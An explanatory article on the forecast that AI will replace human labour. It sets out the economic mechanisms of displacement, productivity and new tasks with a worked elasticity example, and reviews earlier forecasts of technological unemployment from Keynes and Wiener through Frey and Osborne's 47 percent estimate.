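# The claim that AI will replace human labour, and what it leads people to expect about jobs

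## What the claim says and what would make it true

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will replace human labour is a forecast that machines will do most of the work people now do for pay. Engineers, company founders, economists and journalists have made versions of it for as long as computers have existed. Many versions are about particular kinds of work, such as bookkeeping or driving. The strongest recent version is about all work. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* as "a general labor substitute for humans".

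A general labour substitute is a technology that could do nearly all the work people do, including the new work that arises as machines take over the old. The new work is the most important part of this definition. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms some 250 years ago, and the figure is now in the low single digits. As machines took over farm work, people moved to jobs in factories and later in offices. Amodei doubts that people could make such a move again, because a machine with the general range of human mental abilities would also be good at the new jobs.

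### Two senses of "general-purpose"

People often call AI a "general-purpose" technology, and the phrase has two meanings that public discussion tends to run together.

Economists took their criteria for a general purpose technology from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. As Jovanovic and Rousseau summarise them, such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps getting better and so lowers costs for its users, and makes further inventions easier. None of these criteria is about replacing workers. Electricity, the standard example, reached almost every industry while people went on doing most of the tasks in them.

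The other meaning is a machine that can do any task, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) defines AGI by how much computing capacity, or "compute", it takes to do what one person does in a unit of time. The amount is infinite for any kind of work that no program can do, and AGI exists once it is finite for every kind. For some kinds of work, the amount may still be so large that nobody would find using a machine worth the expense.

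Evidence that AI is general-purpose in the economists' sense, as electricity was, is easy to find, but it does little to show that AI can substitute for human labour in general. Economists can study what happened to jobs after electrification, but no economy has ever had a general labour substitute, so the reassuring history of earlier technologies applies to AI only as far as AI resembles them.

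### From capability to employment

A task is one activity, such as searching a pile of documents for those that bear on a lawsuit. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as paralegal. Machines take over tasks, and a job may well survive losing some of them. For example, the economist James Bessen noted that paralegal employment grew as the market for software that searches legal documents boomed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) followed the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010. Some had disappeared because customers no longer wanted the service (boardinghouse keepers) or because the technology behind it became obsolete (telegraph operators). He could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of elevator operators.

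Several steps lie between what AI can do and how many people have work:

- Capability: an AI system can do a given task.
- Exposure: the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up.
- Adoption: the use that employers and workers actually make of it.
- Displacement: the loss of work to a machine that takes over tasks people did for pay.
- Total employment: the number of people with jobs in the whole economy, including jobs that did not exist before.

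An estimate of how many jobs could be automated is not a forecast of how many will be lost, though readers often treat it as one. Many did so with the 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computers.

Even a very capable AI system may not do all the tasks in any job, because most jobs mix tasks that suit a machine with tasks that do not. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Peter McCrory, who holds that post, found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database in which the company's model Claude handled every task. The finding probably reflects what people use Claude for, so it may understate what the model could do.

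Tasks exposed to AI can stay with people for a long time. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists factors that affect whether firms adopt AI: its cost relative to labour, the quality of its output, regulation, customers' preferences and how routine the task is. In the model of *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026), technical capability sets only an upper limit on adoption, which rises gradually towards it. Amodei accepts that adoption will take years in some places, but thinks this only delays the effect on jobs, because start-ups can take business from firms that are slow to change. If he is right, we can learn something from the lag about when jobs will be lost, but very little about how many.

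Adopting AI doesn't have to put anyone out of work, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI usually raises productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. An employer whose staff become 25 percent more productive can sell a quarter more with the same people. This is augmentation, in which workers keep their jobs and produce more. With the same productivity gain, the employer could instead sell as much as before with a fifth fewer people.

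### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The standard account of the later steps comes from Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) distinguishes three effects of technology on the demand for labour.

The direct effect is displacement. Machines take over tasks, people do a smaller part of production, and the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) tends to fall.

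The productivity effect works in the other direction. Cheaper production lowers prices and raises incomes, so people buy more and demand grows for the tasks that workers still do. The size of the effect depends on how much money the machine saves. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker displaces that worker just as completely as a much cheaper one would, but it barely changes prices or incomes and so creates almost no new demand for labour.

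The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. It always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share, but its strength can vary. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slow employment growth over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

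*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models how labour's share of income changes as AI spreads. In the simulation, the share dips and then settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear, or about 60 percent if new tasks fully balance automation. The model assumes that the new tasks are as productive as the automated ones. It also assumes that people will do them, which is the point in dispute.

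Economists call the mistake of leaving out the productivity and reinstatement effects the lump-of-labour fallacy. It is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. Economists first used the phrase against the idea that a shorter working day would reduce unemployment. Anyone who counts the tasks AI can do and subtracts them from the number of jobs commits the fallacy. The general form of the claim does not depend on it, because one can believe that the amount of work has no limit and still expect machines to do the additional work too. Amodei, whom critics accused of the fallacy, agrees that the amount of work is not fixed.

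### A worked example

Within a single industry, whether displacement or productivity has the larger effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In Bessen's simple model, output *q* equals output per worker *A* times the number of workers *L*. Competition drives the price down to the labour cost of one unit, the wage *w* divided by *A*. Demand has a price elasticity *e*, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent.

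If *e* is the same at every price, sales are proportional to (*w*/*A*)^(−*e*). The number of workers is sales divided by output per worker, so if the wage is constant, a rise in output per worker by a factor *A* multiplies employment by *A*^(*e*−1).

Take an industry with 100 workers in which a new tool doubles what each can produce. The price halves.

| Elasticity *e* | Sales, as a multiple of the old level | Workers needed |
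|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 141 |

The same tool cuts employment by 29 percent in one market and raises it by 41 percent in another. Where *e* is above 1, jobs grow faster when technical progress is faster, which is the opposite of what most people expect.

During the nineteenth century output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but the industry still hired rapidly because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Demand later became much less responsive to price. Bessen's very rough estimates show the elasticity of demand falling from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. His explanation is that people value some uses of cloth more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy a first set of clothes. As it gets cheaper they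 buy more clothes, then curtains, until they have all the cloth they want and further price cuts hardly increase sales. US mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though trade accounts for some of that loss.

The example assumes that every unit of output still needs some human work, that the tool costs nothing, and that competition passes the whole saving on to customers. It also assumes that the elasticity stays constant, although in Bessen's estimates it changes over long periods. The wage is assumed not to change because the industry is a small part of the economy and its workers could earn about the same elsewhere.

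### What a general labour substitute would break

The most important assumption is that production always needs some human work, and a general labour substitute would make it false. Suppose that machines do 90 percent of the work in a job. Each worker can then produce ten times as much by spending all day on the remaining tenth, so *A* is 10, and with *e* at 1.5 employment roughly triples. At 99 percent, *A* is 100 and employment rises tenfold. At 100 percent, employment falls to zero. The formula does not predict this drop because it only describes workers with better tools. Bessen writes that once machines replace people completely, demand for the product no longer affects employment, which is partly why he limited his analysis to ten or twenty years.

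Optimists about AI and jobs often appeal to the Jevons paradox, the observation from 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says the paradox helps an occupation only if demand for the work responds strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the people who do it. Much of the argument about AI is over the second condition. Amodei expects it to fail because AI companies look for tasks their models cannot yet do and train the next model on them, so people will not keep the last 10 percent of a job indefinitely. Whether such training can close every gap, including those in physical work, is an empirical question that cannot be settled by modelling demand.

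The simple formula can mislead even when substitution is incomplete. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. Firms in the simulation cannot expand fast enough to absorb the AI workers, so they use the surplus in place of people. Most of the loss comes from reduced hiring, and a smaller part from layoffs. At elasticities of 4 and 8, the rise in unemployment shrinks to 0.7 and 0.3 points, although AI still does about a third of the work. These numbers depend on how the simulation is built. More generally, an elasticity just above 1 protects jobs only when AI raises the output of the people who hold them.

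A general labour substitute would also undermine the assumption about wages. A weaver who lost work to a loom could find a job that no loom could do. If AI can do every job, nobody will pay a person in any job more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. Restrepo derives the long-run result, in which output grows with the supply of compute, wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

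People would not necessarily be out of work in that economy. Compute is scarce, so a person whose work saves some of it still earns something. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, since a fraction of them could always withdraw and produce among themselves in the old way. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people and machines also compete for land and energy, the result no longer holds for wages alone, though Restrepo thinks the possible damage is limited. Amodei is more pessimistic. Comparative advantage implies that people could still trade with machines that were better at everything, but he argues that if the machines were thousands of times more productive, small transaction costs might make the trade not worthwhile, and wages could be very low.

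"Replacing human labour" can therefore mean that people have no jobs, that they have jobs at low pay, or that they earn decent pay that makes up a tiny part of a much larger economy. Restrepo's model supports only the last meaning, and only in the long run. By the estimates he cites, a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers together perform about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Unless software can do human work with far less computing than a brain uses, the labour share would collapse only well after AGI is invented.

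### Frames and expectations

The claim is a forecast, but it is also a frame, which is a way of presenting a subject that emphasises some features over others. The labour-replacement frame presents replacing human workers as the main purpose or effect of AI. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 30 percent of a bookkeeper's week. One can report that AI does 30 percent of a bookkeeper's job, or that a bookkeeper with AI can serve 43 percent more clients. Both statements are true, but most people would expect quite different things after reading them. By the formula above, the number of bookkeepers would fall by 16 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 20 percent at 1.5, but readers can't learn the elasticity from either statement.

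People have to act before they know whether a forecast is right, and sociologists have studied how forecasts affect what happens in the meantime. The central idea of this "sociology of expectations" is that promises about a technology attract money, talent and rules before they are fulfilled (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*). Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think such promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue even though nobody can yet demonstrate the product's value. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, holds that early hype about new fields often far exceeds the results.

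The promises that AI will replace labour could still be true. The amount invested in AI is poor evidence either way, because an inflated promise can raise as much money as an accurate one.

The claim about labour also differs from most technological promises in its audience. Promoters of nanotechnology mainly had to convince investors and governments, while a forecast that AI will do most paid work also reaches workers and their employers. An employer who believes the forecast may leave a post empty before any AI system can fill it, in which case the forecast has caused the loss of a job.

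## 1930 to 2012: earlier forecasts that machines would end work

Economists, engineers and political activists forecast the end of most human work several times before AI became a commercial product, usually when unemployment was high or had recently risen. They disagreed about what would follow. Keynes looked forward to a life of leisure, while Norbert Wiener feared a slump worse than that of the 1930s.

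### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the term "technological unemployment" famous early in the Great Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) defined it as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He wrote the essay for a weekly magazine, *The Nation and Athenaeum*, to persuade its readers to be less gloomy about the economy.

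Keynes thought technology was improving unusually fast. American factory output per head had risen by 40 percent between 1919 and 1925, and he believed farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort within his lifetime. But he called the resulting unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in advanced countries to become four to eight times as high over the next hundred years, which takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year.

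Keynes based his forecast of a fifteen-hour week on a distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which come from wanting to be better off than their neighbours and may have no limit. He expected growth to satisfy the absolute needs, after which most people would rather have free time than more goods. They could then share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts. He worried less about poverty than about how people would use their free time.

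Keynes's hundred-year forecast runs to 2030. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, notes that Keynes predicted a rapid rise in productivity and a sharp fall in working hours. Only the first has happened. According to an essay in Project Syndicate, rich countries are about as wealthy as Keynes expected, yet people with jobs still work 40 hours a week on average, and hours have not fallen since the early 1980s. People used most of the productivity gain to buy more. Demand for a single product can reach a limit, as demand for cotton cloth did in Bessen's study. Keynes expected total demand to reach one too, but so far it has not.

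### Wiener's warning to the car workers' union

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. In 1949 a large company asked him whether it should start making automatic control equipment. He refused to help, and that August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, about what such equipment would do to the union's members.

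In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) described a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from light sensors and thermometers and use them to move the shafts of a machine. Other sensors would send back the position of the shafts so that the machine could correct itself. Engineers could switch the same equipment between many jobs by changing only the instructions on its tape. Unlike earlier machines, which had replaced muscle, this one would replace judgement. Wiener expected it to lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or in as little as two if a war took workers away and forced industry to automate quickly.

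His argument was about pay as well as jobs. Anyone who competes with slave labour, he wrote, has to accept the conditions of slave labour, whether the slaves are human or mechanical. He suggested that the union could make the machines itself and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the idea. He offered to support either course without payment.

Few people took the warning seriously at first. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that others had "pooh-poohed" Wiener as an alarmist. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* recounts that he met union leaders but could not persuade them that the danger was serious. US unemployment was 5.9 percent in 1949, the year of the letter, and 3.5 percent in 1969. A first wave of automation that began in the 1960s eliminated the jobs of more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but there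 was no general crisis.

The same essay criticises Wiener for trusting one argument that felt strong and ignoring what economists knew about how labour markets adjust. Some readers disagreed, pointing out that Wiener had written that the average person would have nothing to sell once machines could do the work of an average brain, which the machines of the 1960s could not do. This is a fair defence of his economics, but the date he gave Reuther was still wrong.

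### Simon's forecast of capable machines and full employment

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who later won a Nobel Prize, helped write some of the first AI programs. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw introduced a program that proved theorems in logic, and at least one of its proofs was shorter than the published one. In 1957 Simon told an audience of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to business and military decisions, that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", according to Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020).

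Simon also made testable predictions. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Simon had said in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. He still stood by the forecast in 1964, with three years to go. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

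Herbert Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates it to 1956, while AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. If he made it in 1965, the deadline was 1985, when no machine could do more than a small part of human work.

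Yet Simon did not expect mass unemployment. The sociologist Daniel Bell wrote in The New York Review of Books in November 1965 that Simon called himself "a technological radical but an economic conservative". Simon's reasoning rested on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by concentrating on the work where their advantage is largest. Suppose a computer is 1,000 times as fast as a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only 100 times as fast as a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then saves either 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation, so a firm with limited computer time will use it for bookkeeping. The firm will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand staff, even though the computer is better at both jobs.

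The example depends on computer time being scarce. When an hour of computer time costs less than 100 hours of a stenographer's pay, and firms can buy as much as they like, they will use computers for dictation too. Simon's two occupations also fared differently than he imagined. Office stenography almost disappeared once managers could type for themselves on personal computers, while more than a million Americans still work as bookkeeping clerks.

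Simon expected the average family income to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. The economist Robert Heilbroner objected that the same growth would bring it to $112,000 in 2045, and he found it hard to believe that people's wants had no limit (Technology Job Is No Excuse, *Automation Anxiety*, 2013). In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon replied that, with a little warning, people could think of reasonable ways to spend that much or twice as much. He added that unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid technical change, and that "the bogeyman of automation" distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the bomb.

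Heilbroner was asking Keynes's question about the limits of human needs. The question remains open at the incomes he had in mind, since the average American family's income in 2006, adjusted for inflation, was only about half what Simon had predicted.

### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that was the most political version of the forecast. The committee's members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Michael Harrington, a well-known writer on poverty. The memorandum was mainly about "cybernation", its term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights.

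The committee argued that the link between income and jobs had become the main limit on production. It reasoned that most people in an industrial economy get the money to buy things from a job. If machines can produce almost unlimited goods with very little labour, the people they displace have to live on small welfare payments and can't buy much. Firms then can't sell all they could make, so they produce less and employ fewer people, which reduces spending further. The country ends up with idle factories and poor families at the same time. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

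The committee was not committing the lump-of-labour fallacy, because it accepted that there were plenty of unmet needs. But it doubted that the people with those needs would have money to spend, and without that spending, Acemoglu and Restrepo's productivity effect would not work.

The committee supported its argument with figures. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963. A durable machine might cost as little as a third of the annual wage of the worker it replaced. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent so far in the 1960s. The committee thought that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out the many who had given up looking.

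Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. The economy was recovering from a recession in the early 1960s, and output per hour usually rises quickly in a recovery because firms make fuller use of their existing staff. Bell quoted an estimate that put productivity growth at about 2.5 percent, in line with the long-run rate, and accused the committee of mistaking changes in particular industries for changes in the whole economy.

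The committee also said that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. A breakdown of job growth from 1957 to 1963 in Commentary's *Automation and the State* suggests how someone could reach such a low number. Governments accounted directly for 46 percent of the growth, government purchases for 19 percent, non-profit institutions for 16 percent and private part-time work for 14 percent, which leaves 5 percent, or about 215,000 jobs. But publicly funded jobs, such as teaching at a public school, are still jobs. The low figure reflects who paid for the new work, and it gives no reason to think that machines had left people with nothing to do.

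The committee had better evidence about who was losing out. Black unemployment was regularly more than twice the white rate, and about 30 percent of Black teenagers in the labour force were unemployed. Mechanical cotton pickers and harvesters had pushed many Black workers off the land and into cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could have filled.

The White House replied politely, but Burck, in *Fortune*, called the committee "offbeat" and predicted that people would remember the computer for keeping the economy growing. Bell, in an earlier piece in *The New York Review of Books*, argued that cybernation theorists relied on "speculation, not fact". He cited a federal survey of ten agencies where data-processing machines had affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years the machines displaced 1,600 of them, and only 2 percent of those, about 32 people, lost their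 jobs. Bell attributed this to steady demand for government staff. The survey therefore shows that computers need not cause layoffs where demand for workers holds up, but it could not show whether demand would hold up elsewhere.

### The commission on automation

Congress responded to the worry about automation by creating a commission in August 1964. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later wrote that the commission's purpose was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its fourteen members included Reuther, Bell, the economist Robert Solow, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM.

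*Technology and the American Economy*, the February 1966 report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, argued that technology puts particular people out of their jobs, but that total employment depends on how fast demand grows. The chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that output per hour in the private economy had been rising by about 3 percent a year since 1947, up from 2 percent in the previous 35 years, and that the labour force would soon be growing by 1.9 percent a year. If hours stayed the same, output would have to grow by the sum of the two, about 5 percent a year, to keep everyone employed. If it grew by 4 percent, employment would rise by only about 1 percent a year, and unemployment would climb by nearly a percentage point annually.

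The Triple Revolution committee had made almost the same calculation. It put the growth needed to stop unemployment from rising at $30 billion a year, then about 5 percent of national output. The two groups disagreed about whether demand could grow that fast. The committee thought it would become harder every year, while the commission thought the government could manage it with taxes and spending.

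From 1964 to 1966 the economy grew by about 6 percent a year. Unemployment had averaged 6.7 percent in 1961. It was about 5.0 percent when Johnson signed the law creating the commission and 3.8 percent when the commission reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014). By 1969 it was 3.5 percent. Bowen credited the tax cuts and other fiscal measures that began in early 1964.

The fall in unemployment during the Vietnam War does not clearly refute the committee, because military spending rose at the same time, and the committee had argued that military and space spending was hiding the true effect of automation. The late 1990s are a better test. In 2000 unemployment was down to 4.0 percent, with defence spending at only about 3 percent of national output. Growth in output per hour is also evidence against the committee. It should have risen if machines had been taking over production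 as fast as the committee believed, but it fell by about half after 1973.

The commission still thought displaced workers needed help. It recommended that the government employ people who could not find other work, guarantee families a minimum income, pay for some workers to move out of declining areas and build a national computer system to match people with vacancies. Its proposal on income was close to that of the group whose diagnosis it had rejected.

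### How IBM played down its machines

Watson joined the commission's discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because IBM made and sold them. His company had already spent more than a decade trying to calm the public. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, reports that a popular 1949 book called computers "giant brains", that *Collier's* magazine asked whether a mechanical brain could replace its readers, and that *Fortune* expected "office robots" to eliminate people from offices.

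In 1957 IBM helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a romantic comedy with Katharine Hepburn and Spencer Tracy, and supplied equipment and the staff to run it. In the film, an efficiency expert brings a computer to a broadcasting company's reference library, and the librarians assume that he has come to get rid of them. He only wants to make their work easier. The computer malfunctions over the misspelt name of an island, and someone repairs it with a hairpin.

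IBM also had to explain its own AI research. Its scientists had written programs that played chess and draughts, which drew heavy press coverage. NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI* quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck's account of what followed. Shareholders asked Watson why IBM was wasting money on games. Sales executives feared that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they ran a campaign that presented the computer as a "quick moron" that could only do what people told it to.

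IBM had a commercial reason to understate what its machines might do, because its buyers were managers. Ensmenger finds that most of the resistance to computers inside companies came from managers, and that the new systems often affected their work most directly. He also concludes that computers displaced few workers in the 1950s and early 1960s, outside a small number of occupations.

Later in the decade, businesses began to complain that computers did too little. The number of computers installed in the United States grew from about 5,400 in 1960 to more than 74,000 in 1970, but in a 1968 survey only half of corporate users were convinced that the investment had paid off. Computers had proved useful for clerical work, but attempts to automate planning and management often failed.

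### Leontief's horses and Rifkin's end of work

The idea returned in the early 1980s, when recession pushed US unemployment to its highest level since the Depression. Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for tracing how industries depend on one another, argued in *National Perspective* (1983) that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He wrote that people would become less important in production, as horses did on farms when tractors arrived. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1900 to about 3 million in 1960.

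The comparison with horses challenges the usual reassurance that higher productivity protects jobs by raising demand. When tractors made farming more productive, demand for food and transport grew, but none of the extra demand went to horses, because the new machines could do everything people had wanted horses for. Horses could not have stayed in use by getting cheaper either, since an owner has to feed a horse however little its work is worth. Leontief expected something similar for workers, though he thought governments could soften the effect by spreading income and leisure more widely.

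Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer and activist, brought the argument to a much larger public with *The End of Work* (1995). He claimed that information technology was eliminating jobs in farming, manufacturing and services at the same time, so no growing sector would be left to hire the displaced workers. He proposed a shorter working week and public support for people who did community work. His readers had just lived through a slow recovery from recession and a series of large corporate layoffs.

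US unemployment was 5.6 percent when Rifkin's book came out. Over the next five years it fell to 4.0 percent, and employers added about 14 million jobs. His forecast was more accurate for factories, where employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. Imports from China account for part of that loss, however. Service industries took on far more people than he had expected.

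### Routine tasks

By the end of the twentieth century, economists had enough data to study which work computers had replaced. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the most influential answer in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a programmer could write down explicit rules for it. By this definition, filing records, calculating a payroll and repetitive assembly are routine, while managing people, diagnosing an illness and driving a truck are not.

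"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change", a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, combined a US Labor Department handbook's descriptions of what workers do in each occupation with employment data for 1960 to 1998. In industries that adopted computers faster, labour shifted more from routine tasks to solving problems and dealing with people. The same shift occurred within occupations and among workers with the same education. The paper estimates that the change in tasks explains about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

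This helps to explain why the earlier forecasters were right that computers would take over clerical and factory tasks but wrong about total employment. Computers were excellent substitutes for people in some work, and they made people more productive in much of the rest. It also shows that workers whose main skill was routine work could suffer serious harm even with full employment.

The finding depends on how people programmed computers at the time. Autor, Levy and Murnane pointed to tasks that most adults found easy but nobody could reduce to rules, such as driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. AI researchers had run into the same problem forty years earlier. Burck quoted Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, who observed that people often cannot explain how they recognise a pattern, yet a programmer had to specify every step.

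### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers became the favourite example for people who expect technology to leave employment intact. Cash machines took over the teller's most obvious task, and the number of machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. But the number of tellers also rose, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, as Autor reported in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015).

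Bessen found that cash machines reduced the number of tellers a typical urban branch needed by about a third between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by over 40 percent, so the total number of tellers changed little. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and accounts. Deregulation also contributed to the growth in branches by letting banks open them in more places.

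The number of tellers fell after 2010, to below 400,000 by the early 2020s, as customers started to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. The cash machine had replaced one of the teller's tasks, but mobile banking removed most of the reasons to visit a branch. Someone looking only at the years up to 2010 would have concluded that automation was good for tellers, which had been roughly true for thirty years.

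### Whether past false alarms count against the present claim

A common argument against the claim about AI is that people have been predicting the end of work for about a century and have always been wrong. Official US unemployment rates, averaged over the year, give a rough check on four of these forecasts.

| Forecast | Unemployment that year (%) | Twenty years later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
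| Triple Revolution, 1964 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Leontief, 1983 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Rifkin, 1995 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The deep recession of 1981 and 1982 explains the one increase better than machines do. The Federal Reserve caused that recession by raising interest rates sharply to bring down inflation.

Unemployment rates leave out people who have stopped looking for work, as the Triple Revolution committee complained. One reader discussing Wiener's forecast pointed out that the share of American men in the labour force fell from 87.5 percent in 1950 to about 70 percent some sixty years later. Part of the fall comes from men spending longer in education and retirement. Over the same period, so many women entered the labour force that the share of all adults with jobs rose from about 56 percent in 1964 to 64 percent in 2000. Some groups of men did badly, but the economy as a whole was not running out of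 work.

The record is good evidence against assuming that because machines displace workers in one industry, they will do the same across the whole economy. It also shows that the people who built the machines were far too confident about dates. Simon's forecasts are a reason to at least double any schedule an AI researcher offers, though a late forecast can still come true, as his forecast about chess did.

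The employment record from 1930 to 2012 is much weaker evidence about a general labour substitute. Someone who believes that people will always find new work would have predicted high employment in that period. So would someone who believes that people will find new work only until machines can do nearly everything, because no machine of the time came close to that. The employment figures therefore cannot show which of them is right.

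The history of horses shows why a long run of good years is not a reliable guide to the future. The American horse population grew for decades as railways spread, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station. By 1900, demand for horses had grown alongside the use of steam engines for seventy years. Engines that could also do the short trips and the ploughing ended that demand within two generations. Unlike horses, people can learn new occupations, own machines and vote for governments that tax machines. Ownership and votes might protect their incomes, but only the ability to learn gives employers a reason to hire them, and only while they can learn work that machines cannot do as cheaply.

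The main reply to the argument from false alarms is that earlier machines replaced only some kinds of task. Looms and tractors replaced physical effort, and the computers that Autor, Levy and Murnane studied replaced work that programmers could describe in rules. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. They can now read handwriting and drive in city traffic, the two tasks that the 2003 study gave as examples of what computers could not do. Anyone who expects people to keep their place in the economy needs to say which valuable work these systems will fail to learn, or will do only at a higher cost than a person.

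## 2013 to 2021: the 47 percent estimate and the definition of AI by the work it replaces

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, both at the University of Oxford, tried to work out which jobs the new learning systems could do. In *The Future of Employment*, they estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", by which they meant automation by computer-controlled equipment. Other researchers had cited the study 7,625 times by August 2020, according to the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*.

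### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

By 2013 Google had cars that drove themselves, a task that Autor, Levy and Murnane had thought safe from computers ten years earlier. Frey and Osborne concluded that, with enough data, a computer could learn almost any task from examples, except for three kinds they called engineering bottlenecks: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, producing original ideas that people value, and dealing with other people. They did not expect machines to take over jobs that depended on these tasks within the next decade or two.

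Their data came from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes what people do in each occupation. The data covered 702 occupations, which accounted for 97 percent of American jobs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions for 70 of these occupations and labelled each one 1 or 0. A 1 meant that existing equipment could do every task if enough data were available. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

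To extend the 70 labels to the other 632 occupations, they chose nine features from O*NET that measure the bottlenecks:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

O*NET rates most of these features by level. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is near the bottom and open-heart surgery is near the top.

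They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It gives each occupation a score *f*, and occupations with similar features get similar scores. It then converts the score into a probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Frey and Osborne classed every occupation with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk. These occupations made up 47 percent of employment in 2010. Another 19 percent was in the medium group, between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent in the low group.

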